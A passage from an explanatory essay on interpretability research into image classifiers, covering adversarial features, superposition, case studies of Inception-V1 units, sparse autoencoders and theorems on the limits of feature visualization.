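In one version, each category had a fixed wrong target, so all the dogs might be labeled "cat". A network that learned only the features people can see would classify real dogs as cats. In the other version, the targets were random. The table shows how often the second network correctly classified unaltered photographs from CIFAR-10 and a simplified version of ImageNet.

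| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards random categories | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards fixed wrong categories | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing is right about 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% accuracy is especially striking because the visible content of the training images pointed to the wrong answers. Eric Wallace objected that the second network might have acquired what the first had learned, since the first network's errors determined the labels. Ilyas and colleagues replied that only the imperceptible patterns could have carried that information.

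If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a clean visualization can be accurate and still leave out part of what the network uses. They draw this conclusion themselves, and cite the 2017 article among approaches whose priors hide features that are meaningful to the network.

However, Ilyas and colleagues studied tiny changes to photographs and the output of whole classifiers, so their experiment does not show that the static from an unconstrained search for one unit is useful in the same way. Some adversarial examples don't involve useful features. Ilyas and colleagues mention a set that Preetum Nakkiran constructed, from which a second network could not learn to classify photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular network's weights. Static caused by such a bug would be safe to remove.

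The distinction between visible and invisible features may also be less sharp than it seems. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some patterns look meaningless on their own but are entangled with features people recognize. A clean picture of fur might then show only the recognizable part of a response that also depends on less obvious details. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), as its title indicates, denies that these patterns are real features.

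### Networks trained to resist adversarial examples

In adversarial training, researchers alter images to cause as many errors as possible, then train the network to classify them correctly. Fel and colleagues cite several studies in which visualizations of the resulting networks had fewer high-frequency patterns. Ilyas and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They prove that, in a simple mathematical model with two categories, adversarial training can bring the gradient closer to the direction between the two categories' average members.

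Suppose that for the earlier linear unit, with weights (3, 4) and best image (0.6, 0.8), the first number in each pair stands for a visible shape and the second for invisible static. The best image then contains more static than shape. If adversarial training reduces the second weight to 0.5, the best image becomes about (0.99, 0.16), which is nearly all shape. The picture is clearer because the unit has changed, and no regularizer was used.

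A clean picture from a robust network is therefore better evidence about what drives its units than an equally clean picture that depended on a strong prior. But it is evidence only about that network, because an ordinary network of the same design might still respond to the static.

### Superposition as an explanation

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes that much of the problem comes from superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. The features then can't all be at right angles, so activating one also slightly activates others. Suppose a "dog" feature has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 50 unrelated features. Raising one of them by 0.2 adds 0.02 to "dog", but raising all 50 by 0.2 adds 1. An ordinary photograph activates few of them at once, while an adversarial example can activate many. The adversarial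 example looks like noise because it combines faint traces of many unrelated things.

Gorton and Lewis tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability on small networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to adversarial examples, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a larger image classifier, adversarial examples from a multi-step search activated 2.8 times as many sparse-autoencoder features in the last stage as ordinary images did, but a simpler one-step attack made almost no difference to that number. Nobody can yet directly set the amount of superposition in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis could not show how much of its vulnerability superposition causes. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also connects adversarial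 vulnerability to superposition.

On this account, the static does activate the unit, but mostly through interference that is weak in ordinary photographs. A clean picture could then be a better guide to the unit's normal behaviour, though it would be incomplete if the unit takes part in several features and the picture shows only one.

### Buckner on artefacts

Buckner argues that some patterns are artefacts, a third category besides useful features and meaningless noise. Artefacts arise from the way a system processes its input, but they can still be informative. A lens flare in a photograph shows where the light was coming from, although there was no flare in the scene. Sunlight flickering through the trees of a forest on Buckner's cycling route in Germany reliably triggered a migraine aura, a jagged disturbance of vision. The aura was a perfect sign of cycling through that forest on a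 sunny day, but it was not a feature of the forest.

In the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, a pattern's success at predicting labels does not show that it belongs to dogs or cats themselves. A pattern also isn't necessarily an artefact because people can't see it. Buckner points out that some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that most humans can't. People may also partly perceive the patterns in adversarial images. In an experiment by Zhou and Firestone that Buckner describes, people guessed which labels computers would give to apparently meaningless images, and did much better than chance.

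Buckner suggests looking for the causes of each kind of pattern, checking whether it persists across different methods, and testing what happens when it is changed. Image generators also once produced checkerboards, which engineers could reduce after tracing them to the generators' strides. Researchers could train similar networks with different strides and compare their feature visualizations. Static that changed with the stride would probably be a product of the network's design.

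According to Buckner, whether something counts as an artefact also depends on the purpose of the investigation. Someone who wants to know which objects in photographs activate a unit may be right to remove the static, but someone studying how an attacker could activate the unit needs to keep the static.

Researchers can test how much the static affects a particular unit's response to photographs. If n is the static image, scaled to length 1, they can replace each photograph x with x − (x·n)n, which removes that pattern. Suppose photographs of dogs originally produced an average activation of 8. If the average stays close to 8, the unit does not depend on that pattern to respond to dogs. If it falls to 3, and removing random patterns has no such effect, then a clean picture of fur omits a pattern that matters to the unit's response. Researchers would need to repeat the test with static from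 several searches, since a unit may be sensitive to many such patterns.

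## Case studies of single network units

Researchers have studied a few units of Inception-V1 closely enough to check their visualizations against other evidence. That evidence agrees well with the pictures of the network's curve-detecting units. The first picture of a unit that responds to fur was misleading, and a unit that responds to both cats and cars raises doubts about whether single units are the right thing to visualize.

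### The curve detectors

*Curve detectors*, which Nick Cammarata and colleagues published in 2020, examines ten units in layer mixed3b whose visualizations each show curves at a different angle. The team chose curves partly because they are easy to draw and partly because curve detectors are only a small step beyond the edge detectors that most researchers already accepted. They wanted to show that the units respond to curves themselves and not to something that accompanies them, that they do so across many sizes and colours, that they have no important second function, and that together they cover every orientation.

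The visualizations mainly support the first of these claims. Every image showed curves, even when the researchers set the search to produce varied images, so a second, equally strong preference is unlikely. But a weaker one might not appear in these images.

Photographs can reveal a unit's weaker preferences. For unit 379, one of the ten, the researchers sampled ImageNet images at every level of activation. The images that activated it most contained curves like those in the visualization. At weaker activations the curves were too flat or slightly at the wrong angle, and near zero the images mostly had straight lines or no arcs at all. This largely rules out the possibility that the unit responds to curves at high activations and to something quite different at lower ones.

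Cammarata then sorted more than 800 of these images by hand without seeing their activations. His labels matched the high activations well, but high activations are rare. The researchers therefore weighted each level of activation by how often it occurs, so that 100 images with an activation of 10 count as much as five images with an activation of 200. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's activity.

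*Curve detectors* attributes much of the other 45% to labelling errors and noisy images. Cammarata had looked at so many curves that he began to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was really there. To find curves he had missed, the researchers made feature visualizations of the previous layer's features that had affected unit 379's activation for each photograph. Many of these visualizations contained subtle curves, but they might have looked curved even if the photographs had no curves, because many units in that layer detect lines and simpler curves. The evidence that the unit has no second function is therefore weaker than the evidence that it responds to curves.

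Drawings of plain curves rule out the possibility that unit 379 detects only clocks, although many of the photographs that activated it most strongly showed them. Some of the drawings raised its activation to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs, and changing the colour made little difference. The researchers also drew angles to test whether any shape with the right orientation would activate the unit. It responded when either side of the angle lined up with part of the curve that activates it most, and more strongly when both did. Rounding off the corner raised the activation further, which shows that the unit responds more to curves than to angles. Its response is fragile, however, because barely visible changes in a curve could move the activation by several standard deviations.

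When the researchers gradually rotated a photograph that activated one of the ten units, that unit's activation fell and the next unit's rose. This suggests that the units detect the same feature at different orientations. The ten units leave some gaps between orientations, and other units that respond to curves in two directions partly fill them.

Unlike all these tests, the network's weights don't depend on which images the researchers tried. Olah and colleagues found that each curve detector has positive connections from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, arranged along the shape of the curve, and negative connections from simpler detectors with the opposite orientation. They found no sign in the weights of a second main cause of activation, though they did not understand many of the small weights.

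The curve detectors feed units in the next layer that respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, so their response to curves is unlikely to be a by-product that the rest of the network ignores. Theories such as Millikan's define what a state represents by how the rest of the system uses it. On those theories, these connections are also the most direct evidence on whether the units represent curves.

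Finally, *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes an artificial network whose weights the researchers set by hand, using what they had learned about the original. Its units responded to drawn curves of various sizes and orientations much as the original units did. Their explanation of the original units was therefore complete enough to build a working curve detector. Because the comparison used drawn curves, the original units could also be doing something else when they process photographs.

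Olah and colleagues conclude that any other cause of firing must be rare or weak. Later work suggests that curve detectors also occur outside convolutional networks. The 2025 paper *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports curve detectors in the second layer of a vision transformer. Together they cover all angles, and one of them builds its response from line-detecting features.

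Even for these units, the visualizations contain unexplained small lines that stick out at right angles to the curves, like the teeth of a comb. *Curve detectors* suggests that the units may have learned these lines from wheel spokes and clock markings, or that the lines may help the network detect fur. The lines might also be a side effect of how the network computes curves, in which case they would raise the activation without being part of what the unit detects.

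A unit's picture can also contain a curve without the unit being a curve detector. Unit 406, in the next layer, at first seems to detect upward-facing curves, with puzzling responses at two other angles. In photographs, it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. Cammarata and colleagues think it is better described as a detector of tilted circles, but they acknowledge this is a judgement call.

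### Unit 143 and the diversity term

Unit 143 in layer mixed4a is the one that first seemed to respond to dogs' heads and then to fur. Its first visualization had eyes and edges that curved only downwards. To find out whether the unit needed all of this, *Feature Visualization* used a diversity term. The search produces several images at once and pays a penalty if they are too similar:

maximize f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … − λ · (sum of the similarities between pairs of images)

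The measure of similarity comes from research on imitating artistic styles. For each pair of channels in a layer, it multiplies the two channels' activations at each position and adds up the products. This gives each image a table of numbers, and the similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their tables. The cosine is 1 when one table is a positive multiple of the other.

Suppose one channel detects eyes, another detects fur, and an image has an eye in one place and fur in another. Swapping the two leaves the table unchanged, so the similarity is still 1. Replacing the eye with more fur lowers the similarity to 0.71. The term therefore rewards images for containing different patterns, not for rearranging the same ones.

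With the diversity term, some images for unit 143 had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards, so the article described the unit as responding mostly to fur texture. If an image without eyes still activates the unit strongly, eyes are not necessary, but they might still increase the activation. If the activation were 10 with eyes and 6 without, for example, "fur texture" would leave out part of what the unit responds to.

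Drawing conclusions from what the diversity term adds to an image is risky. *Feature Visualization* warns that the term can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes, and can separate things unnaturally. Varied images for a unit in layer mixed5a showed several types of ball, but did not clearly separate footballs from golf or tennis balls.

A spoon also activated the unit, which suggests an even broader description, "brownish texture". Researchers could test how much the colour matters by tinting photographs of dogs blue, and if the activation hardly changed, "brownish" would be wrong.

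### Unit 55 and polysemantic units

Visualizations of unit 55 in layer mixed4e, made with the diversity term, show cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues describe the unit as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They call such a unit polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. No broader description seems to cover everything that activates unit 55.

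A unit can respond to images that look very different without being polysemantic. For example, some units in Inception-V1 respond to dogs' heads whether they face left or right. It can also be hard to tell whether two things are unrelated. *SALVE* reports a feature in another network that responded to both churches and petrol pumps, but the pumps were tall and column-shaped, like church towers, so the feature may not be polysemantic.

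Olah and colleagues argue that unit 55 does not respond to something cats and cars share, because its visualizations show eyes, whiskers and furry legs in some places and shiny car fronts in others. This is persuasive, but the pictures could contain a shared pattern that people can't see. Removing the whiskers from photographs of cats and the shiny surfaces from photographs of cars, then measuring the unit's response, would be a stronger test.

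Polysemantic units can make a visualization misleading even if the search works perfectly. Suppose a unit computes

activation = 1.0 · cat + 0.8 · car

where "cat" and "car" measure how strongly an image shows each. An image can't show unlimited amounts of both, so suppose that cat² + car² can be at most 1. As with the linear unit earlier, the best image has the same proportions as the weights. The length of (1.0, 0.8) is √1.64, or about 1.28, so the best image is (1.0/1.28, 0.8/1.28).

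| Image | Cat | Car | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a cat | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Only a car | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Result of the search | 0.78 | 0.62 | 1.28 |

The search produces a mixture of cat and car that doesn't appear in a photograph of either one. Someone who saw only this image might conclude that the unit detects furry machines, although it may never have received an image of one.

The result also depends on how cat and car compete for space in the image. If the amounts of cat and car could add up to at most 1, the image that activates the unit most would be a pure cat, with an activation of 1.0, and it would not show that the unit also responds to cars.

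The nine photographs that activate the unit most might also fail to show that it responds to cars. If cats produced activations between 0.7 and 1.0 and cars between 0.5 and 0.8, all nine could easily be photographs of cats.

A diversity term can also help. Suppose the search makes two images and subtracts the cosine of the angle between them from their total activation. Two copies of the mixture score 1.28 + 1.28 − 1 = 1.56. One pure cat and one pure car score 1.0 + 0.8 − 0 = 1.8, the best possible result. But this works so well only because there are two images and the unit responds to two kinds of thing. A third image would have to resemble at least one of the others or show something the unit does not respond to.

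### Superposition

Olah and colleagues found a clue to why polysemantic units exist. Layer mixed4c has a unit that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads the information about cars over several units that mostly detect dogs, rather than keeping a separate unit for cars. The researchers call this superposition and suggest that it frees units for more important tasks.

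Suppose a layer has only two numbers with which to represent dogs, cars and boats. It could assign each a direction, 120 degrees apart:

- dog: (1, 0)
- car: (−0.5, 0.87)
- boat: (−0.5, −0.87)

A unit in the next layer can detect dogs by measuring how far the two numbers point in the dog direction. A dog alone gives 1. A car or a boat alone gives −0.5, which the unit changes to zero because it cuts off negative values. So the layer can represent all three without confusion if they appear one at a time. If a dog and a car appear together, the dog result falls to 0.5. Superposition therefore works best for things that rarely occur in the same image.

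Polysemantic units do not always indicate superposition (*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*). For example, if the cat-car unit had a neighbour that computed 0.8 · cat − 1.0 · car, both units would be polysemantic, but together they would represent only two features, so there would be no superposition.

### Visualizing directions instead of units

If a network spreads its features over several units, visualizing one unit at a time may be a mistake. A combination of units corresponds to a direction in activation space, which has one dimension for each unit in a layer. For the two units above, adding 0.8 times the second to the first gives

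(1.0 · cat + 0.8 · car) + 0.8 · (0.8 · cat − 1.0 · car) = 1.64 · cat

The cars cancel out as long as the calculation uses the second unit's value before the network sets negative values to zero. Activation maximization in this direction would produce an image of only a cat.

Such directions are hard to find. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than single units do. The random directions it shows were "hand-picked for interpretability", and according to the article, researchers had almost no idea how to select meaningful ones.

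Sparse autoencoders are now the most common way to look for them. A sparse autoencoder approximates each list of activations, a, as a sum of learned directions d₁, d₂ and so on, all of length 1:

a ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant and each z is the strength of one feature. One common version is trained to minimize the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths. In the cat-car example, a cat produces the activations (1.0, 0.8). Describing them with one direction per unit takes strengths of 1.0 and 0.8, a total of 1.8. A single "cat" direction takes a strength of only 1.28, so its penalty is lower.

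Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to five early layers of InceptionV1. Some of the resulting features detected curves at angles between those of the known curve detectors. A unit that responded to curves in two directions split mainly into three features, one for each direction and one that still responded to both. With a larger sparsity penalty, the feature for both directions grew weaker and the other two grew stronger, as you would expect if the combined feature was a failure of the autoencoder. Gorton also split a unit that responded to boundaries with fur on one side into a general boundary feature and a feature specific to fur. She presents these results as examples, not as a systematic test.

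*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) made a larger comparison, randomly sampling 640 visualizations per layer from both raw neurons and sparse-autoencoder features. The researchers and 16 students with no special knowledge of the field judged whether each visualization was interpretable, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no" without knowing whether it came from a neuron or a feature. Both groups found the features significantly more interpretable than the neurons in every layer, although features in the middle layers were harder to interpret than those in early and late ones.

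Random sampling and blind ratings make this much better evidence than a few striking examples. But the raters saw real photographs and patches of them, not synthesized images. The researchers rejected activation maximization because they considered it less effective and harder to interpret for vision transformers. The result therefore supports using features instead of neurons, but it isn't evidence for feature visualization. Raters can also find a feature interpretable and be wrong about what activates it.

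Other researchers examine how features affect a network's output. *SALVE* generated an image for a "golf ball" feature, and the image had the texture of a golf ball. It also tested similar features by changing the network's weights. Suppressing a "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and had little effect on other categories. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes a method that activates a feature while the network processes a blank white picture, then has a language model describe what it "sees". This method doesn't require searching for an image.

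### Whether the features belong to the network

A sparse autoencoder is itself trained, so its features might reflect that training more than the network under study. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, an autoencoder that learns only to reconstruct activations cannot reliably separate them without further assumptions. Suppose every photograph with a cat also contained a car. A single "cat with car" direction would need a strength of only about 1.81, compared with 2.56 for separate cat and car directions, so the sparsity penalty would wrongly favour the single direction.

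Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The 2025 study of vision transformers used TopK autoencoders, so the 7% to 9% results may not apply to it.

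Korznikov and colleagues then tested autoencoders on language models, where nobody knows the true features. They compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they had constrained either the directions or the patterns of activation to random values. The ordinary ones scored 0.90 on an automated test of interpretability, and the partly random ones scored 0.87. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that common interpretability scores do not always distinguish a trained language model from one with random weights.

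These results make interpretability weak evidence that the network uses a feature. The blind comparison in vision transformers showed that features were easier to interpret than neurons, but it did not show that they were easier to interpret than the features of a partly random autoencoder. Feature visualization raises the same concern, because activation maximization will produce a picture for any direction, even one that a researcher made up and the network doesn't use.

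A more demanding test is whether a second autoencoder finds a feature that does the same thing. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained several autoencoders on the same layer of an image network, starting each from different random values. Li paired each sampled feature with its closest match in another autoencoder, removed the two features separately from the network's activations, and compared the effects on the network's output. A pair passed if the two effects differed by at most half the size of the sampled feature's effect.

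| Network and layer | Features per autoencoder | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% |

None of the pairs passed when the second autoencoder's directions were random, so this test distinguishes learned features from random ones much better than the interpretability scores did. The results suggest that many features reflect something in the network itself, but also that many depend on a particular training run. Feature splitting, where the second autoencoder divides a feature into several parts, may explain some of the failures but seems to explain few of them. Replacing the single match with a weighted combination of all the second autoencoder's features raised the number of passes at DINOv2's layer 6 only from 304 to 345, out of 2,560. Li trained each autoencoder on 4,000 images, so more training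 data might improve the agreement.

### How researchers choose their cases

Case studies can show that a visualization is accurate for one unit and misleading for another, but not how common either result is. Cammarata and colleagues chose curve detectors because they seemed likely to be understandable. The ten curve detectors are about 0.1% of the neurons in Inception-V1, and the project took months instead of the week the researchers expected. Units 143 and 55 are not a random sample either, since *Feature Visualization* uses them to illustrate particular problems.

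*Curve detectors* argues that such long investigations are usually unnecessary, because a few seconds with the visualizations and photographs reveal a unit's main function. The researchers understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance. But the first picture of unit 143 gave the wrong impression, and these cases don't show which experience is more typical. Olah and colleagues say that thousands of hours of studying neurons convinced them that most are understandable, which is a valuable judgment from experience rather than a count of the neurons they understood.

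Testing a random sample of units would help estimate how often feature visualizations mislead. Suppose researchers picked 30 units at random, wrote down what each visualization suggested, and then tested those descriptions with photographs, drawings and the network's weights. If visualizations were misleading for 10% of all units, the chance of finding no misleading ones among the 30 would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Finding none would therefore be good evidence that the true rate was below 10%, but finding none among ten units chosen for their clarity would be almost no evidence about the rate. Some experiments on how well people can predict a network's responses have compared hand-picked units with random ones for a similar reason.

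## A theorem about maxima and a comparison of processing paths

Even a large random sample of units could not guarantee that the next visualization will be accurate. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues proved in *Don't trust your eyes* (2024) that no such guarantee exists for most kinds of function, including neural networks in general. They also found that a standard network processes visualizations and photographs quite differently through most of its layers.

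### Two ways to be unreliable

*Don't trust your eyes* defines unreliability once in words and once in symbols, and the two definitions don't match. In words, a visualization method is unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test data. In symbols, a method m is unreliable if there are two units u and v for which

m(u) = m(v), although u and v behave differently

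Suppose two units respond identically to every photograph, but one's picture shows fur and the other's shows wheels. This case fits the definition in words, and it means the pictures depend on something besides the units' responses to photographs. Now suppose two units have the same picture of fur, but one also responds to cars. This case fits the formula, and the picture leaves out part of what that unit does.

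A method can have either fault without the other. If it produced the same grey square for every unit, nobody could change a unit's picture, but units that behave very differently would share one. If it listed a unit's responses to every possible grid of pixels, units with the same list would always behave alike. But two units that respond identically to all photographs could still have different lists, because they might respond differently to noise.

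Geirhos and colleagues altered networks in ways that completely changed their visualizations but barely affected their accuracy. A regulator therefore can't rely on visualizations alone to audit someone else's network. But most developers have no reason to disguise their networks, so doubts about visualizations of ordinary networks need other evidence.

### Predicting a unit from its extremes

The theory is generous to feature visualization in one respect. It assumes that the search always finds the true maximum, and that the researcher also gets the image with the lowest activation. For a unit that computes a function f, the visualization consists of these two images and their activations:

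Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

Pixel values and activations lie between 0 and 1. A decoder, D, is any rule that turns these four items into a prediction of f(x) for every other image x. It could be a formula or a person's judgement. The theory measures understanding by how good these predictions are.

An image with a single pixel is enough to show the difficulty. Let x be the pixel's value, and compare two units:

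f(x) = x²⁰

g(x) = 1 − (1 − x)²⁰

Both have their lowest activation, 0, at x = 0 and their highest, 1, at x = 1, so their visualizations are identical.

| x | f(x) | g(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | almost 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | 0.999999 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | almost 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If x were the share of an image covered by fur, f would respond only to images that are nearly all fur, while g would respond even to small patches. Both functions increase with the amount of fur, but the visualization doesn't establish even that, because it doesn't show what happens between the extremes.

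Someone who has seen only the visualization must make the same prediction for both units. At x = 0.5, a prediction of 0.5 is off by almost 0.5 for each unit, and any other prediction is worse for one of them.

Predicting the midpoint is always possible, which is the content of Proposition 1. There is a decoder D such that, for every function f and every image x,

|f(x) − prediction| ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2

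This decoder uses the two activations and ignores both pictures. Theorem 1 is that, for many classes of function, no decoder can guarantee anything better. For every decoder D and every f in the class, the class contains another function f′ with the same visualization, Φ(f′) = Φ(f), for which

largest error over all x ≥ (f′_max − f′_min)/2

The proof uses a pair of functions much like x²⁰ and 1 − (1 − x)²⁰, but built from straight pieces. One stays at the minimum until halfway between x_min and x_max, then climbs to the maximum. The other reaches the maximum by then and stays there. At the halfway point they differ by the full range, so any single prediction is wrong by at least half the range for one of them. A large enough neural network can reproduce any function made of straight pieces, so the theorem also covers neural networks.

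Theorem 2 is about the easier task of predicting only whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum. With m = (f_min + f_max)/2, this means predicting whether f(x) > m. For every decoder and every f that isn't constant, there is again an f′ with the same visualization for which the decoder gets at least one image wrong. The following table combines these results with some related theorems.

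| What the researcher knows about f | Can they predict f(x), even approximately? | Can they predict which extreme f(x) is closer to? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a trained neural network | No | No |
| It changes by at most L per unit of distance | No | Only if L is small |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It only rises, or only falls, as pixel values rise | No | No |
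| It is convex (it curves upwards, like a bowl) | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several pixels plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one pixel plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The row for trained networks is weaker than it looks, because it includes every network that would be the best possible fit to some data. The two functions qualify because they fit data constructed for the proof. The result is not specifically about networks trained on photographs.

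In the one-pixel example, the limit L must be at least 1 for the activation to get from 0 to 1. If L were 1.2, the activation at x = 0.5 would have to lie between 0.4 and 0.6, but if L were 2, it could be anything from 0 to 1. Networks with a small L also tend to resist adversarial examples, which gives a theoretical reason, besides their clearer pictures, to trust visualizations of robust networks more.

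The best and worst images for a weighted sum of several pixels don't determine its response to other images when each pixel can take any value from 0 to 1. The search sets every pixel with a positive weight to 1 and every pixel with a negative weight to 0, so the picture shows only the signs of the weights. The best image for the earlier linear unit showed its weights exactly because the image had a fixed length. Leaving aside the scaling of activations, units with weights (3, 4) and (6, 1) both have (1, 1) as their best image, with an activation of 7, and (0, 0) as their worst, but the image (1, 0) gives 3 for one unit and 6 for the other. As *Don't trust your eyes* points out, adding a regularizer could make such units predictable again. The squared penalty described earlier is an example.

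### How far the theorems reach

A decoder that always outputs x²⁰ is exactly right about one of the two units in the example and badly wrong about the other, so its accuracy in practice depends on which units it is applied to. Similarly, suppose you know only that a town's hottest day last year was 20 July, at 34°C, and its coldest was 15 January, at −8°C. Mathematically, 20 April could have been as cold as 15 January, but a mild day would probably be a good guess because you know how seasons work.

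People can use visualizations to predict some units' responses better than chance. *Don't trust your eyes* attributes this to a fortunate match between the people and the units, and adds that the same people would do worse than chance on other possible units with the same visualizations. This hardly matters if training rarely produces those other units. The paper leaves open how often it does, because answering that would require knowing which networks training tends to produce. It argues that its counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn easily, which makes them possible but not necessarily common.

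The theorems also cover every possible grid of pixels, and a decoder fails if it is wrong about a single one. A decoder that mistook one unit for another would fail even if the two differed only on static, which would not matter to someone who cares only about photographs. The units in the worked example differ much more seriously, by about 0.9 on average across all values of x, but the theorems do not distinguish such cases from harmless ones.

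Researchers also rarely rely on a single maximum and minimum. They often make several varied images and look at dataset examples. *Don't trust your eyes* argues that the results extend to these practices, since two simple functions could share their five or ten highest points and still behave very differently nearby. That is true, but it applies to any finite set of measurements, including ordinary tests on photographs. If nothing else is known about a function, no finite number of measured activations determines its other activations.

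One advantage of randomly chosen photographs over maxima is that they can show how well a researcher's predictions generalize. If a researcher predicts whether a unit's activation will be high or low for 1,000 random photographs and is right for 950 of them, they can expect to be right for roughly 95% of other photographs from the same collection, whatever function the unit computes. Neither a maximum nor the nine photographs that activate the unit most support this inference, because they were selected for being extreme.

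In principle, researchers could escape the theorems by visualizing a whole distribution of images, as Zhou and colleagues try to do. With β again setting the unit's influence, anyone who knew exactly both their distribution, q(x), and that of natural images, p(x), could work out the unit's response to every natural image, apart from a constant:

f(x) = (1/β) · log(q(x)/p(x)) + constant

In practice people see only a few samples from q. Raters in Zhou and colleagues' study saw four images per feature, which give much less information about f than the full distribution would.

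A later theoretical paper, *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025), reached a similar conclusion about explanations of single predictions, such as the gradient at one data point. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it narrows the possible functions to a less complex set, where complexity is roughly how well the functions in a set can fit random labels. By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if all we know about a function is that it has gradients everywhere. It becomes informative if we also know that the function's gradients and curvature are small. They suggest that developers could either disclose such properties or provide explanations that hold for a whole region around a data point. A visualization might likewise become more informative if it came with a measurement of how quickly the activation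 falls as the image changes.

If simpler functions are easier to understand from their maxima, people should also find more linear units easier to interpret. *Don't trust your eyes* tested this on 84 units of Inception-V1 by starting searches from photographs that already activated each unit strongly and measuring how much the gradient changed direction between steps. Units whose gradients turned less during the first few steps tended to have higher human interpretability scores, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between turning and interpretability. The relationship was weaker over all 512 steps, and another measure of linearity, how far the search strayed from a straight line, showed no relationship with interpretability (0.02). The paper calls this very preliminary evidence.

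### Comparing visualizations with photographs

The theorems don't establish whether visualizations mislead in ordinary trained networks. To investigate this, Geirhos and colleagues compared how Inception-V1 processes visualizations and photographs. They reasoned that if a visualization for "cat" shows how the network recognizes cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They used visualizations of units in the last layer because training ties each of these units to a known category.

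For each layer, they listed the activations that an image produced and compared this list with the list for another image, using Spearman's rank correlation. This measure ranks the activations in each list and compares the rankings. It is 1 if the order is the same and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They then put the result on a scale set by photographs:

score = (V − D)/(S − D)

V is the average correlation between visualizations and photographs of the same category. S is the average between two photographs of the same category, and D is the average between photographs of different categories. For example, if S were 0.4, D 0.3 and V 0.32, the score would be 0.2. A score of 1 means that a cat visualization resembles cat photographs as much as the photographs resemble each other, and a score of 0 means that it resembles them no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does.

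Comparing all 1,000 categories would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so the researchers chose ten at random and made ten visualizations for each. They used only photographs that the network had classified correctly. The score stayed near 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers and then rose. Two other measures of similarity gave the same pattern.

Low scores in the earliest layers are not very surprising. Those layers respond to edges and colours, so two photographs of cats may be hardly more alike there than photographs of a cat and an aeroplane. S − D is then small, which also makes the score unstable. If the gap were 0.02, a change of 0.005 in V would move the score by 0.25. The researchers left out layers where the gap was below 0.01 and smoothed the curve across neighbouring layers. They accept that a visualization may differ from photographs in its low-level features.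 The low scores in the middle layers are more troubling, because units there respond to more complex patterns, including parts of objects.

A reviewer asked whether the scores were low only because visualizations are unlike the training images. The researchers therefore recalculated S and D using ImageNet-V2, which has new photographs of the same categories, and NINCO, which has photographs of things that belong to none of them. Within each set, photographs of the same category still resembled each other more than visualizations resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. So unfamiliar photographs do not produce the same effect. But NINCO's photographs show unfamiliar objects in a familiar style. Drawings of cats would be a useful further comparison because they look quite unlike photographs but still show cats.

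### Does a different path mean a different feature?

*Don't trust your eyes* concludes that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. This goes further than the evidence. A unit for "cat" has to respond to cats from the front and from behind, and these views probably activate different units in the middle layers, so several paths can lead to the same category.

Still, the processing path matters, as it did for the gull chicks and the red rod. If a visualization activates the "cat" unit through units that photographs of cats rarely activate, its visible features may have little to do with how the network recognizes cats. A low score removes one reason to trust the picture but doesn't show that the picture is wrong.

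The score also depends on units that contribute nothing to the category. Imagine a layer with five units, and suppose that only the units for whiskers and ears raise the score for "cat":

| Unit responds to | Cat on a sofa | Another cat on a sofa | Cat visualization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whiskers | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Ears | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Sofas | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Carpets | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Wheels | 0 | 0 | 0 |

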